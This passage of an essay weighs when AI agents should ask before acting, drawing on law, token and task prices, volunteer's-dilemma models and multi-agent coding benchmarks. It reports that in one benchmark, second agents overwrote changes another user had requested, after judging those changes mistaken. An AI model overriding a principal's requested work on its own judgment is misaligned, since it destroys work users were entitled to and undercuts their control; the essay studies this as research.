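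Repainting a friend's kitchen as a surprise might also take 600 minutes, but most people would think it reckless. The amount of work is the same, so effort can't explain the difference. Unlike the scarf, the paint changes a room the friend has to live in. If putting the kitchen back would take 1,200 minutes, asking saves an average of 180 minutes instead of 60, and the surprise would have to be worth more than three hours to justify not asking.

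### Uninvited help in law

Courts have to decide whether asking mattered when an uninvited helper wants money afterwards. Legal systems descended from Roman law handle these disputes under *negotiorum gestio*, the management of another person's affairs without a mandate. Jansen (2012), in *Management of Another's Affairs without a Mandate (Negotiorum Gestio)*, gives the example of someone who secures a dilapidated house while its owner is away. The helper may be able to reclaim expenses. The owner can demand an account of what the helper did, anything the helper gained by it, and damages if the helper managed the affairs badly.

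The Roman institution grew out of social duties between people close to each other. From the 18th century on, lawyers increasingly thought of it as an imaginary contract, in which the law presumes that the owner would have agreed. Jansen describes a modern economic version of this idea, in which the law supplies a "hypothetical contract" because high transaction costs kept the two people from making a real one. In the decision rule, this means *k* was too large, as when a neighbour can't reach the owner before the roof falls in.

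This reading also limits the help that qualifies to measures that prevent harm. Jansen adds that nobody has to put up with interference that is merely useful. By that standard, an assistant who spent half a day renaming 400 files while the user sat at the next desk would have a weak claim to payment, because the work was only useful and asking first would have taken a minute.

National laws differ a great deal. Under the Austrian civil code, interfering in someone else's affairs is normally unlawful. German law is much more generous to helpers and allows claims for personal injury and sometimes for payment, whereas Scots and French law don't recognise a claim to payment for the helper's services. Traditionally, most of these systems have made it easier for the owner to claim against the helper than the reverse. Good intentions are irrelevant to the owner's claims, and an honest and careful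 mistake about what the owner wants doesn't entitle the helper to recover expenses.

During the 20th century, some courts experimented with awarding payment to professional helpers. French and German judges have since become stricter, mainly because of cases involving unwanted medical services and heir hunters, who searched for dead people's heirs without a mandate and then wanted payment. An heir hunter may work for months and deliver a real benefit, but the heir never had the chance to decline.

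European jurists wrote an explicit version of the ask-first norm into the Draft Common Frame of Reference, a set of model rules for private law. It isn't law in force, and von Bar (2008), in *The Launch of the Draft Common Frame of Reference*, calls it an academic draft. Under Book V, a helper who intervenes to benefit someone else (the "principal") needs a reasonable ground for acting. Helpers lack one if they had "a reasonable opportunity to discover the principal's wishes" and didn't use it, or if they knew or should have known that the principal was against the intervention.

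A helper with a reasonable ground for acting can recover reasonable expenses and, if the work is part of the helper's profession, the usual fee. The helper must also, as far as is possible and reasonable, keep the principal informed and seek consent to further steps. Someone who acted without a reasonable ground can still be covered if the principal approves promptly afterwards, but bears the risk that the principal won't approve.

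The wording is wider than a duty to ask, because a helper might learn the principal's wishes from a relative or a letter of instructions. It is still close to the norm that step 1 is about. The drafters say they want to respect the principal's freedom of action and control as far as possible. The test is whether the helper could reasonably have found out what the principal wanted, regardless of how much work the helper did.

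The rule in Book V is better evidence of how some prominent jurists justify asking than of a European consensus, because Book V does not summarise what European courts do. The group of scholars that wrote the 2006 principles on benevolent intervention also worked on the draft, and Jansen criticises those principles for treating rescue as the model case and describing existing law unfairly.

The common law, the tradition of England and the United States, has no general institution of this kind and lets uninvited helpers claim payment only in particular circumstances. The classic English case is *Falcke v Scottish Imperial Insurance Co* (1886), in which the owner of a mortgaged insurance policy had paid premiums on it. The Court of Appeal held that the payments gave him no priority over the mortgagee. Lord Justice Bowen explained that working or spending money to preserve another person's property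 doesn't by itself create a debt, since "liabilities are not to be forced upon people behind their backs".

The Volokh Conspiracy, an American legal blog, describes a harsher example. A man discovered that an employee of the stockbroker Dean Witter was corrupt. He feared the employee and doubted the firm would believe him, so he went along with the scheme until he had solid evidence and then reported it. The employee went to prison, and the man entered a witness protection programme on a much lower income. He had saved the firm a lot of money, but the court refused him compensation because he had no good excuse for not talking to the firm before collecting evidence.

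### Whether refusing payment is about effort

These rules puzzle economists because the law usually makes people pay for the harm they wrongfully do to others but seldom lets them charge for benefits that others didn't request. *Private Production of Public Goods*, a law review article, notes that efficiency seems to favour treating the two alike. People have too little reason to provide benefits they can't charge for, just as they have too little reason to avoid harms they don't pay for.

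*Consent and Exchange* defends the requirement of advance consent on economic grounds. Without this requirement, a helper could deliver a service first and let a court set the price. The helper would then hold a put option, the right but not the obligation to sell at a certain price. A window cleaner could wash the windows of a whole street and send everyone a bill. Even if courts valued the work correctly on average, bad window cleaners would enter the business, because householders would pay them something just to stay away.

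In this economic explanation, an ask-first norm protects people who would otherwise have to buy clean windows or pay to avoid them. They need that protection however long a window takes to wash, so the explanation has little to do with wasted labour.

Step 1 has a good defence. The law usually gets helpers to ask by withholding payment from those who don't, which works because their labour is valuable to them. A decorator who paints a stranger's fence without asking loses a day's wages, but would lose nothing by guessing if the owner had to pay regardless. So a decorator who asks first may well be doing it to save effort, even if the court refuses payment in order to protect the owner.

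The reply is right about the decorator's motive, but step 3 depends on the norm's purpose, which here is to keep owners from having to pay for work they never ordered. Wasted effort is the penalty that gets decorators to follow the norm. Similarly, many motorists keep to the speed limit to avoid a fine, but the road outside a school would be no safer if the fine were abolished.

The reply doesn't apply to the wheelchair case either, because a stranger who offers a push doesn't expect to be paid. The penalty for not asking is disapproval, which doesn't depend on how much effort the push took.

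Where the law does rely on wasted effort as the penalty, that penalty is weaker when the work takes little effort. A helper whose work takes no effort loses nothing when a court refuses to pay for it, and could wash windows across a city without asking, in the hope that a few householders will be grateful. The householders still have as much reason to want to be asked first. Making the helper pay for damage would still give the helper a reason to ask, since that penalty depends on *H* rather than *e*.

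## How cheap AI labour is and who pays for it

According to step 2 of the argument, AI labour costs almost nothing. This could mean that the price per token is low, that the price per task is low, or that whoever needs the result doesn't wait long for it. Providers charge by the token, a short piece of text that is often only part of a word. The price of a task is the total charge for all the tokens an agent reads and writes while doing it. Even when tokens are very cheap, a job that needs millions of them can be expensive and run all night.

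### The price of a token

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it cost $37.50 per million tokens. In December 2024, Microsoft's Phi 4 answered more PhD-level science questions correctly than GPT-4 had, at $0.12 per million tokens, about 300 times less. These figures come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the cheapest model able to reach a given score. It estimates that the price of GPT-4's performance on those questions fell by a factor of 40 a year. For other tests and scores, the factor ranged from 9 to 900. The steepest falls were the most recent, and Epoch AI is less sure that those will last.

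Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds a much slower fall over a later period. Zhu combined 21,024 posted prices with estimates of each model's capability to measure how token prices change when capability stays the same. From January 2025 to July 2026, these prices fell by about 40% a year (95% interval 10% to 59%), compared with 89% for Epoch AI's slowest rate, a factor of 9 a year. The rates differ partly because Epoch AI follows the cheapest model at each capability level, while Zhu averages over the whole market. But prices for the cheapest capable models in Zhu's data also fell by only 37% to 57% a year, so the later period probably matters too.

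The decline came in steps, when new models appeared. Half of it came in February and September 2025, and Zhu finds no decline from January to July 2026. Starting the calculation one month later lowers the annual rate of decline from 40% to 35%. Zhu therefore warns against using a rate from so short a period to forecast later prices.

### The price of a task

Cheaper tokens don't guarantee cheaper tasks, because newer models often use more tokens per task. As Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Price of Progress*, if the price of computation falls tenfold but a slightly better result takes a hundred times as much computation, the bill rises tenfold.

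Between April 2024 and November 2025, the estimated cost of running a whole benchmark fell by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 a year for a given score, but rose by a factor of 3 to 18 for whichever model was best at the time. Someone who always wants the best model may therefore pay more, even though last year's quality has become much cheaper.

Their evidence is weakest for software, which is closer to an agent's everyday work than exam questions are. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, the price of reaching a given score fell by an estimated factor of 4.7 a year. The 90% interval runs from 0.7 to 32, and a factor below 1 would mean the price rose.

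Zhu's data don't show whether the price per completed task is rising or falling. Three estimates, all ending in July 2026 but starting in different months, give a rise of 36% a year, a rise of 120% and a fall of 38%. Each estimate's uncertainty interval includes zero change, and Zhu has withdrawn a per-task result from an earlier version of the paper. The main problem is that the token counts come from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to all the earlier months.

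Epoch AI is more confident, estimating that the price of AI falls by a factor of 13 each year. Zhu explains that this estimate uses the cheapest option at each level of performance, across models and reasoning settings. Zhu has per-task prices for only 14 of the 87 models selected this way, too few to test the estimate.

In any case, step 2 is about what the work costs now. A price can fall quickly and still be high.

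### A bug fix and an open conjecture

Programming problems like those in SWE-bench Verified are a good example of ordinary agent work. Gundlach and colleagues found that by November 2025, some models cost thousands of dollars to run on all 500 problems. At $1,000 to $5,000 a run, each problem costs $2 to $10. Most people would call that cheap for a bug fix, though not free.

Averages like these can leave out the cost of failed attempts, which users also pay for. *WorkFactory* (2026), which calculates the cost of professional tasks from token counts, excludes trials that crashed and tasks that no trial completed. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, finds that long tasks aren't expensive when AI models succeed at them, but points out that models fail most long tasks and probably succeed at the ones that happen to be cheap.

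Clear instructions can prevent some of the waste. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) tested agents on five programming tasks, using different descriptions of each. On one task, an agent that did little reasoning succeeded 47% of the time with only the original bug report. With more structured descriptions, agents succeeded 99.6% of the time. Extra reasoning was almost as effective, at 99%, but users pay for reasoning by the token. The description made much less difference on the other four tasks, where agents mostly succeeded anyway.

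Mathematical research is far more expensive. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI models one attempt at each of 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. An attempt ended when the model produced a proof or disproof that passed a computer check, spent $300, or worked for 72 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, one for $218 in 15 hours and the other for $247 in 16 hours. The other four models solved none.

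Most of Astra's attempts therefore produced nothing usable. They also cost more than intended. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so the software that tracked spending used those of an older model, which were about half as high. One attempt found a solution but cost $405, too much for the solution to count. The other 65 failed and cost between $545 and $572 each, or at least $35,000 in total. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that, including later attempts with larger budgets, Astra solved five of the conjectures for a total of over $220,000.

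These attempts failed because the problems were hard, so asking the user a question wouldn't have helped. But a misunderstanding could waste just as much money. Some of Erdős's problems can be read in several ways, and Bloom chose one reading before any model started. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier agent's work on a problem in which the word "density" was ambiguous. The agent disproved the claim on one reading and proved it on another, while a third reading is still open. A mathematician may be glad to have both answers, but a user who wanted only the third would have paid for two they didn't need. Doing the task both ways is a good substitute for asking when the task is a budget report, but not when each version costs hundreds of dollars.

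### Who pays for the wasted work

A neighbour who spends Saturday pruning the wrong branch loses the day, but when an AI agent spends all night on the wrong conjecture, the agent loses nothing and the user or the user's employer pays. Epoch AI notes that the cost of running a model, unlike the cost of training it, recurs with every use, so ten wasted attempts cost ten times as much as one.

How much the user notices the cost of a wasted run depends on the contract. Programmers often pay by the token, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) measures its spending at standard per-token prices. On a subscription with a usage limit, a wasted run adds nothing to the user's bill, and the provider pays for it if the user never reaches the limit. If the run uses up the allowance, the user can't do other work with the AI until the limit resets.

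The effort term *e* in the decision rule therefore gets smaller, and the user bears it instead of the agent. The rule gives the same answer whoever bears it, but an agent that asks protects the user's money rather than its own time. Models like Horvitz's count only losses to the user, so they have to include the agent's effort when the user pays by the token.

Unrequested work is harder to justify when an agent does it on a metered account, because the agent spends the user's money, while a volunteer who tidies a folder unasked uses their own time. Few users would object to a ten-cent charge for such work, but many would object to $200.

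### When a wasted run justifies a question

Suppose there is a 10% chance that an agent has misunderstood what the user wants, and the only harm would be wasted work. Asking a question takes a minute of the user's time, worth one dollar. Asking is then better if a misunderstanding would waste more than ten dollars of work, since the expected waste would be more than one dollar.

| | Two-dollar task | Two-hundred-dollar run |
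|---|---|---|
| Running time | 10 minutes | 15 hours |
| Expected waste of money | $0.20 | $20 |
| Expected loss of time | 1 minute | 1.5 hours |
| Cost of the question | $1 | $1 |
| Better choice, counting money only | Act | Ask |

The break-even price is $10, but it depends heavily on how sure the agent is. If there is a 50% chance of a misunderstanding, the agent should ask before any task that costs more than $2, whereas at 1% it should ask only before tasks that cost more than $100.

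Counting the user's time can change whether the agent should ask, even for the cheap task. If the user waits for the result, a wasted attempt costs $2 plus ten minutes of their time, or $12 in total at $1 a minute. The question then saves $1.20 on average and is just worth asking. If the user does something else in the meantime, the delay costs much less, and the agent should usually start without asking.

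Nobody watches a 15-hour run, but a mistake still delays the right result by most of a day. If each hour of delay costs five dollars, asking first saves $27.50 on average instead of $20. A deadline can make the loss much larger. If an agent starts at six in the evening and finishes the wrong analysis at nine the next morning, even a cheap second run would finish too late.

The agent has to ask while the user is still there to answer. If it asks at ten past six and the user has gone home, the run may not start until morning. Asking would then cause a certain delay of about 15 hours to avoid a 10% chance of a similar delay. If an hour of delay costs more than about $1.40, starting without an answer is better, provided that a mistake would waste only time and money.

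An agent can also limit the loss by showing the user early results. If there is a 10% chance that the agent has misunderstood the task, and the user can recognise the misunderstanding after the agent has spent $5, the expected waste is only 50 cents, although looking at the results takes some of the user's time too.

Small tasks can add up to a large one. If an agent makes the same kind of change in 100 places, at $2 each, all based on one assumption about what the user wants, a wrong assumption wastes $200. The agent should ask once before it starts, even though no single change would justify a question.

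### Where labour is nearly free

Step 2 is a fair description of the shared folder. Suppose the agent uses 2,000 tokens on each of the 400 files, at a hypothetical price of $3 per million tokens. The whole job then costs $2.40, which is equivalent to 2.4 minutes of the user's time at a dollar a minute. Using 2.4 minutes instead of zero in the earlier calculation raises the expected saving from a question about renaming from 3 minutes to 3.24, still less than the five minutes the question takes.

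The same is true of most small jobs that an agent finishes in minutes, such as drafting an email, editing a document or fixing a simple bug. Avoiding wasted effort is rarely a good reason to ask about these jobs unless the agent is very unsure what the user wants. It is still a good reason to ask before overnight runs, large batches of work and problems that need long reasoning from the most expensive models. A one-minute question there can save tens of dollars on average, even when the agent is probably right about what the user wants.

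An agent may not know in advance how much a job will cost or how long it will take. Astra disproved the same conjecture in all six attempts, but the cost ranged from $47 to $271 and the time from 5 to 19 hours. A spending limit helps because the agent can start without asking and check with the user before going over it. But the agent needs accurate price information to stay within the limit, and in the Erdős runs spending reached as much as $572 under a $300 limit.

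## Duplicated work and conflicting changes

When agents work for a few cents, users and their colleagues can each afford to start several at once. An agent may be right about what its own user wants and still repeat or break another helper's work. In step 1 of the argument, preventing both problems counts as a single reason to ask first. But when agents are cheap, repeated work costs much less, while conflicting changes may become more common.

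In *The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination* (1994), Malone and Crowston define coordination as "managing dependencies between activities". Activities that don't depend on each other need no coordination. For example, an agent renaming files for one department and an agent booking a flight for another can safely ignore each other.

Malone and Crowston pair common dependencies with ways of managing them. Three workers who need the same machine can use it in order of arrival, keep to fixed time slots, let a manager decide, or bid for it. A group can assign tasks by the same methods. If one job must finish before another starts, the workers can follow a set sequence or notify each other. If one person makes something that another will use, the two can adopt a common standard, or the maker can ask the user.

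Duplicated work results from poor task assignment. Conflicting changes come from a dependency that *Coordination Theory*, a P2P Foundation wiki page, calls "fit". For example, if one engineer designs a car's engine and another designs its body, the two designs have to fit together in the same car, even if each is excellent on its own.

Malone and Crowston list more than a dozen coordination methods, including asking, and don't claim the list is complete. So even if ask-first norms help people coordinate, a group may be able to coordinate just as well without asking.

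### What a surplus result costs

The user can throw away a second list of proposed names for the 400 files. But if two agents rename the files directly, using different schemes, the folder may end up with half its names in each style.

Duplicated work can do harm beyond the wasted effort when the task has effects outside the computer. If two agents each pay the same invoice, they waste little effort, but the company pays twice. The extra payment counts under *H* in the decision rule because its size doesn't depend on the effort of making it. Duplication is a weak reason to ask only when the user can discard the extra result, as with a draft.

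### When one volunteer is enough

Groups have long had the opposite problem, in which nobody does a job because everyone expects somebody else to. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) models this as a game. Each of *N* people gains *b* if at least one of them does the job, and each volunteer loses a smaller amount, *c*. They all decide without knowing what the others will do. A person does better by volunteering only if nobody else volunteers, so neither choice is always best.

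Suppose everyone holds back with the same probability, *q*. A volunteer is certain to get *b* − *c*. Someone who holds back gets *b* unless all the others hold back too, which is worth *b*(1 − *q*^(*N* − 1)) on average. In equilibrium, where nobody can do better by changing their behaviour, the two values are equal, and so

*q* = (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*N* − 1)).

Suppose five colleagues share the folder, and a tidy folder would save each of them eight hours. Tidying it by hand takes four hours, so *c*/*b* is 0.5. The other rows of the table show what happens as tidying takes less time.

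| Effort per helper | *c*/*b* | Average number of volunteers | Chance that nobody volunteers | Average surplus labour | Average number of pairs of volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 minutes | 0.5 | 0.8 | 42% | 52 minutes | 0.25 |
| 48 minutes | 0.1 | 2.2 | 6% | 60 minutes | 1.9 |
| 4.8 minutes | 0.01 | 3.4 | 0.3% | 12 minutes | 4.7 |

If tidying the folder takes half a day, there is a 42% chance that nobody does it. If it takes five minutes, somebody almost certainly does it, but two or three others usually duplicate the work.

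The surplus labour in the table is the work done by every volunteer after the first. As the job gets shorter, the surplus rises slightly at first, because the extra volunteers add more time than the shorter job saves, and then it falls. Cutting the job to a fiftieth of its length reduces the surplus by a factor of only about 4.5, though 12 minutes shared among five people is still very little.

The last column matters more if the volunteers' changes can conflict, since any two people working on the folder at once may get in each other's way. The average number of such pairs rises about eighteenfold. Diekmann's game doesn't include this harm, because a second volunteer only wastes effort.

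*Let George Do It* points out that larger groups are more likely to have no volunteer in this model. When *c*/*b* is 0.5, the chance rises from 25% for two people to 42% for five and approaches 50% in very large groups. When *c*/*b* is 0.01, it never exceeds 1%. So when acting takes little effort relative to its benefit, a group has little need to ask whether anyone will do a task and more need to find out whether somebody already is.

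Diekmann (1993) notes that the game also has *N* other equilibria, each with one particular person volunteering and the rest holding back. These waste no labour, but a group usually can't reach one without coordinating, for example by asking a question or using a rota.

### Locks and a shared record

A lock lets a helper claim a task or file so that others leave it alone for a while. *Before the Pull Request* (Sarkar, 2026) measured how much duplicated work locks prevent by simulating up to 32 agents that repeatedly picked tasks from a common pool. The agents chose freely in one version, had to lock a task before working on it in another, and used both locks and a shared record of finished tasks in the third.

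| With 32 agents | Completions that repeated finished work | Conflicting edits | Different tasks finished per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | 78% | 410 | 2.33 |
| Locks only | 64% | 138 | 3.84 |
| Locks and a shared record | 0% | 48 | 8.00 |

Locks alone left most of the duplication in place, because a lock only stops two agents from doing a task at the same time. Once the first agent finishes and releases the lock, another can do the same task again. The record prevents this by showing that the task is done, and agents can check it without interrupting a person.

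The simulated agents were simple programs rather than language models, and their tasks were abstract units of work, so real agents would produce different percentages. Sarkar also built the coordination tool that the simulation tested. Neither limitation much affects the point about locks, which follows from what a lock does.

Duplication here wasted labour and also kept the agents from other tasks. With the record, they finished more than three times as many different tasks in each round. If users are waiting for those other tasks, repeated work makes them wait longer even when it costs nothing.

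The record did less to prevent conflicting edits, in which one agent overwrote a value that another had set. There were still 48 of these. An agent can't tell from a list of finished tasks whether two unfinished ones will fit together.

### Two users and one codebase

In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested the harder problem with language models. Their benchmark, ParallACT, contains 155 pairs of programming tasks. Each pair represents two developers who ask separate agents for different changes to the same project. By default, neither agent sees the other's request.

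In 85 of the pairs, both requests require changes to the same piece of code. Mediratta and colleagues call these pairs contradictory. For example, one developer wants a list sorted without regard to capital letters, and another wants the option of sorting it in reverse. Each agent may replace the same sorting command with a version that does only what its own user asked for, even though a single command could do both.

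The other 70 pairs are complementary, meaning the two changes have to work together. One agent might write a function that returns a plain list, while the other writes code that expects a set of labelled values. Each piece is reasonable on its own, but the second can't use what the first produces.

For each contradictory pair, Mediratta and colleagues checked that a correct solution to both requests exists, but that correct solutions to the separate requests fail when simply combined. For the complementary pairs, they checked that neither solution is enough without the other. The results therefore show how well agents handle such conflicts, but don't measure how often the conflicts arise in everyday work.

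Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 attempted 50 contradictory and 35 complementary pairs of requests. The table gives the share of pairs in which the final code satisfied both requests. Costs are relative to those of one agent that sees both requests. Each cell lists the cost for contradictory pairs first.

| Arrangement | Contradictory pairs solved | Complementary pairs solved | Relative token cost |
|---|---|---|---|
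| One agent sees both requests | 62% | 86% | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Two agents, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% | 1.17 / 1.14 |
| Two agents, each told that the other exists | 26% | 60% | 1.14 / 1.21 |
| Two agents that can exchange messages | 20% | 63% | 1.42 / 1.43 |
| Two agents told to agree on each change first | 22% | 71% | 1.63 / 1.43 |
| Two agents that exchange messages and see both requests | 56% | 83% | 2.74 / 1.31 |
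| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 77% | 1.18 / 1.12 |

Even the agent that saw everything failed on 38% of contradictory pairs, mostly because it wrote code that didn't meet the requirements. The drop in success rate from 62% to 16% is therefore a better measure of the effect of the lack of coordination. Across six combinations of other models and agent software, the average success rate also fell, from 60% to 19% on contradictory pairs and from 72% to 53% on complementary ones.

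Telling the agents about each other produced no statistically reliable gain for Claude. Messaging recovered little of the loss and used more tokens. The best messaging arrangement gave each agent a private inbox and told the two to agree on each change before making it. It reached 32% and 77%, but on contradictory pairs it cost more than twice as much as a single agent.

More work by each agent on its own half would not have closed the gap. When Mediratta and colleagues let agents check their code against the tests that would later grade it, a single agent with both requests solved 98% of contradictory pairs, while two agents, each with the tests for its own request, solved only 38%. This is strong evidence that abundant labour does not remove the need for coordination, because the extra effort improved the separate parts much more than it helped them fit together.

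### Why messages helped so little

In 88% of the conversations about contradictory pairs, the Claude agents discussed the code that both needed to change, and in 59% they reached a concrete agreement. But about a third of messages went unread, and agents read only 21–23% before making their first edit. They tended to check for messages at the start and end of their work, and by the end the other agent had often written incompatible code.

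Some agents agreed on a correct design and still failed. In a few cases, each agent left the other to combine the code.

Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CooperBench*, had found similar problems when agents knew from the start that they were teammates. CooperBench contains 652 tasks based on 12 open-source libraries. In each task, two agents add different features in separate copies of the code and can message each other at any time. A task counts as solved if the combined code passes the tests for both features.

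Pairs of agents using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved about 25% of the tasks, roughly half as many as a single agent that had to add both features. These models are older than Claude Opus 4.8, so the exact rates are out of date, but the newer benchmark suggests better models haven't removed the gap.

In CooperBench, agents spent as much as a fifth of their steps on messages. The messages reduced the number of merge conflicts, in which software can't combine two sets of edits automatically, but didn't reliably increase the number of tasks solved. In one case, two agents agreed on which lines each would edit but failed because they hadn't discussed what values their code should use.

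Asking questions was also less useful than announcing a plan. The conflict rate was 29.4% when an agent's first message contained a plan and 51.5% otherwise. Pairs that avoided conflicts sent about two plans for every question, while pairs with conflicts sent 1.3. Khatua and colleagues think the questions were a symptom of trouble rather than its cause, which is plausible because confused agents have more to ask.

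An announcement also has the advantage that it can help even if nobody replies. An agent that reads "I will change lines 40 to 60 of this file" knows what to avoid. In one CooperBench conversation, an agent asked which approach its partner preferred and never got an answer, so both carried on with assumptions that might not match.

In a small test with 46 tasks, adding agents lowered the success rate from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30% with four. One agent may give a better result than four, even for a user who can afford four.

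### How often changes conflict on GitHub

Benchmarks built around conflicts can't show how common conflicts are. Evidence from ordinary projects comes mainly from GitHub, a website where developers store code and collaborate. A developer or agent usually edits a separate copy of the project, called a branch, and then asks the maintainers to merge the changes into the main version by submitting a pull request.

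In *AGENTICFLICT*, Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) tried to merge 107,026 pull requests written by AI coding agents and found that 27.67% conflicted with the main version. The typical conflicting request involved two files, although a few involved far more.

This rate probably isn't representative of all agents' work. Ogenrwot and Businge started with 932,791 pull requests but kept only those still open or closed without a merge, because a merge erases the evidence of any earlier conflict. Leaving out merged requests may well have raised the rate. The study also has no comparable sample of pull requests by people, so it can't show whether agents cause more conflicts than people do.

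Agents' changes can conflict with each other as well as with the main version. Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026), in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, examined 33,596 agent pull requests in 2,807 projects and found that 79.4% were open at the same time as another agent's request in the same project. The overlap was concentrated in a minority of busy projects (40.2%).

Xu and colleagues then tried to merge one pair of simultaneous requests from each of several hundred projects. The requests conflicted in 19.8% of pairs from the same agent product and 41.7% of pairs from different products. Over a quarter of the conflicts between files arose because one agent had changed a file that the other had deleted. In another 15%, both agents had created a file with the same name but different contents.

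Subramanian, Xu and Karthik (2026), in *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents*, found a weaker gap between products when they compared pairs within the same 60 projects. Conflict rates were 28.3% for the same product and 43.3% for different products, a difference that chance could plausibly explain (p = 0.078). They no longer claim that mixing products causes additional conflicts. Part of the original gap may have come from the kinds of projects that use several products.

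The reanalysis also gives good evidence that duplicated work and conflicting changes are separate problems. Subramanian and colleagues found 6,945 pairs of simultaneous pull requests with nearly identical titles, which suggests that two agents were doing the same job. In 79.6% of these pairs, the agents had edited no files in common, so software that looks for overlapping edits would miss most such duplicates.

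These merge tests detect only overlapping text, but two changes can merge cleanly and still break the program. In ParallACT, clean merges that broke the program accounted for 53% of agents' failures on complementary pairs. The GitHub rates may therefore miss many of the conflicts that matter most to users.

### Whom to ask

Under an ask-first norm, the helper usually asks the person who requested the work. That person can explain what they want but may not know what anyone else is doing. In ParallACT, each developer could have approved their own agent's change in good faith, and the two changes would still have conflicted.

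The same is true in the shared folder. As calculated earlier, asking before renaming prevents an average loss of 30 minutes if there is a 10% chance that the renaming will break 20 spreadsheet links, but only if the person answering knows about them. If the user knows about a colleague's spreadsheet only one time in five, the question prevents an average loss of six minutes and takes five, so it is hardly worth asking.

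Asking the colleague directly would prevent the full 30 minutes of expected damage, but the helper has to work out which colleague to ask. Sending a five-minute question to all ten people with access to the folder would take 50 minutes, more than the expected damage. The file's editing history may show which one or two people have used it recently.

Even the right person may not know about a conflict, and a narrow question may not reveal it. Subramanian and colleagues examined 167 pairs of conflicting pull requests and found that in 47.3%, the two requests edited no files in common. These conflicts arose because the branches had started from different versions of the project and so also carried older differences. In those cases, a developer who asked "Which files are you changing?" would have received a correct answer and still missed the conflict.

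An agent can sometimes check for itself instead of asking. If it has permission to read the department's spreadsheets, it could search them for links to the 400 files. A search that found nine in ten of the links would prevent 27 of the 30 minutes of damage without taking anyone's time. An agent has an advantage here because it can search hundreds of spreadsheets with little effort, which few human assistants would do before renaming some files.

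If one manager wants a folder arranged by client and another wants it arranged by date, an agent can learn about both wishes by looking, but it still has no right to choose between them. Malone and Crowston treat such conflicts of interest as part of coordination, and they include managerial decision in their list of methods. The agent should take the disagreement to both managers or to someone with authority over the folder, since its own user's permission isn't enough.

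### When locks, branches or turns can replace a question

Locks work best when the job is short and everyone uses them. If an agent locks the folder for three minutes while it renames the files, colleagues hardly notice. A lock that lasts all afternoon makes them wait. If the agent crashes, the lock stays in place unless it expires automatically, as Sarkar's locks do. Locks are also voluntary, so a careless agent can ignore them. A lock wouldn't protect the spreadsheet links, which would break as soon as a colleague opened the spreadsheet after the renaming.

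Branches let everybody work at once and postpone conflicts until someone combines the results. They suit work that takes little effort to produce, because a user can discard a bad branch without affecting anyone else's work. Subramanian and colleagues report that testing whether two branches will merge takes a median of 0.02 seconds, and they recommend checking every pair when the check is this fast. Asking a person would take longer. Code can merge cleanly and still fail, so the project also needs tests that run on the combined version.

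If an agent could repair conflicting branches, cheaper labour might reduce the harm of conflicting changes. Mediratta and colleagues used a model trained to resolve merge conflicts to combine the work of unaware agents. Success on contradictory pairs rose from 14% to only 16% for Claude, and from an average of 9% to 19% for the other models. But the resolver came from CooperBench, where Khatua and colleagues had trained a very small model to settle trivial differences such as formatting. A capable agent that saw both requests would probably do better.

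Taking turns comes close to testing this, because the second agent starts from the first one's finished code and has to fit its own change around it. This worked almost as well as giving both requests to one agent, and it used about as many tokens as having two agents work separately. Giving each agent a second turn used many more tokens and didn't reliably improve the results.

In contradictory pairs, the second agent overwrote the first one's changes in 23% of hand-offs. Across all runs with overwriting, the final code met the first user's request 37% of the time, compared with 73% in runs without it. Showing agents the history of earlier edits raised overwriting from 15% to 30% of hand-offs. Transcripts suggest that agents compared those edits with their own instructions, judged them to be mistaken attempts, and replaced them. A note explaining that another user had requested the change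 might prevent this, but Mediratta and colleagues didn't test one.

Taking turns also takes time. Subramanian and colleagues simulated different schedules for handling pull requests on 97 real projects. Handling one request at a time prevented any two from editing the same files at once, but made the whole series take a median of 167% longer. A program that delayed only the requests it predicted would overlap removed about 92% of the overlaps and added 65% to the time. Two agents sharing a folder can easily wait a few minutes for each other, but hundreds of agents in a large company couldn't each wait for all the others to finish.

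Agents can also name one of themselves as the owner of the contested code. In the ParallACT tests where agents saw both requests and could exchange messages, they assigned an owner in 85% of their conversations about contradictory pairs. Agents that did so succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for those that didn't. The difference may be partly due to easier tasks, since agents probably agree on an owner more readily when the conflict is simple.

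Most of these arrangements depend on keeping changes separate or putting them in order. An agent can draft an email separately, but it can't isolate a sent email the way it can isolate a code change on a branch. If two agents might send conflicting messages to the same customer, they need to use a lock, assign an owner or ask before either sends one.

### When the user is the other helper

Users also change their own files while an agent is working. Suppose a user asks an agent to shorten a report, and the agent first asks whether it has the right version. The user confirms that it does. Ten minutes later, the user notices a mistake and rewrites the second paragraph. If the agent then saves its shortened version over the file, the correction is lost, because the user's answer was correct when given but out of date by the time the agent finished.

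Ogenrwot and Businge's conflict rate is the closest available evidence on how common this is. The study doesn't distinguish whether the conflicting edits to the main version came from the user, other people or agents. Smaller changes conflicted less often. The rate was 9.9% for pull requests with a median of two changed lines, and nearly 30% for those with a median of 25. Agents could therefore avoid some conflicts by making changes in small pieces.

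An agent should also check the file again just before saving. If the user has changed it, the agent can usually keep the user's version and redo its own part, because repeating its work takes seconds and overwriting the user's could waste ten minutes of writing. The agent needs to ask only if the new edits make it unclear whether the user still wants the original job done, for instance if the user has started shortening the report by hand.

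## The recipient's time for attention and review

Even when an agent avoids every conflict, its user still has to review the work. If the agent has renamed 400 files, the user has to notice the change, work out the new naming scheme, check some of the names, and decide whether to keep them. This takes the same amount of time no matter how quickly the agent worked.

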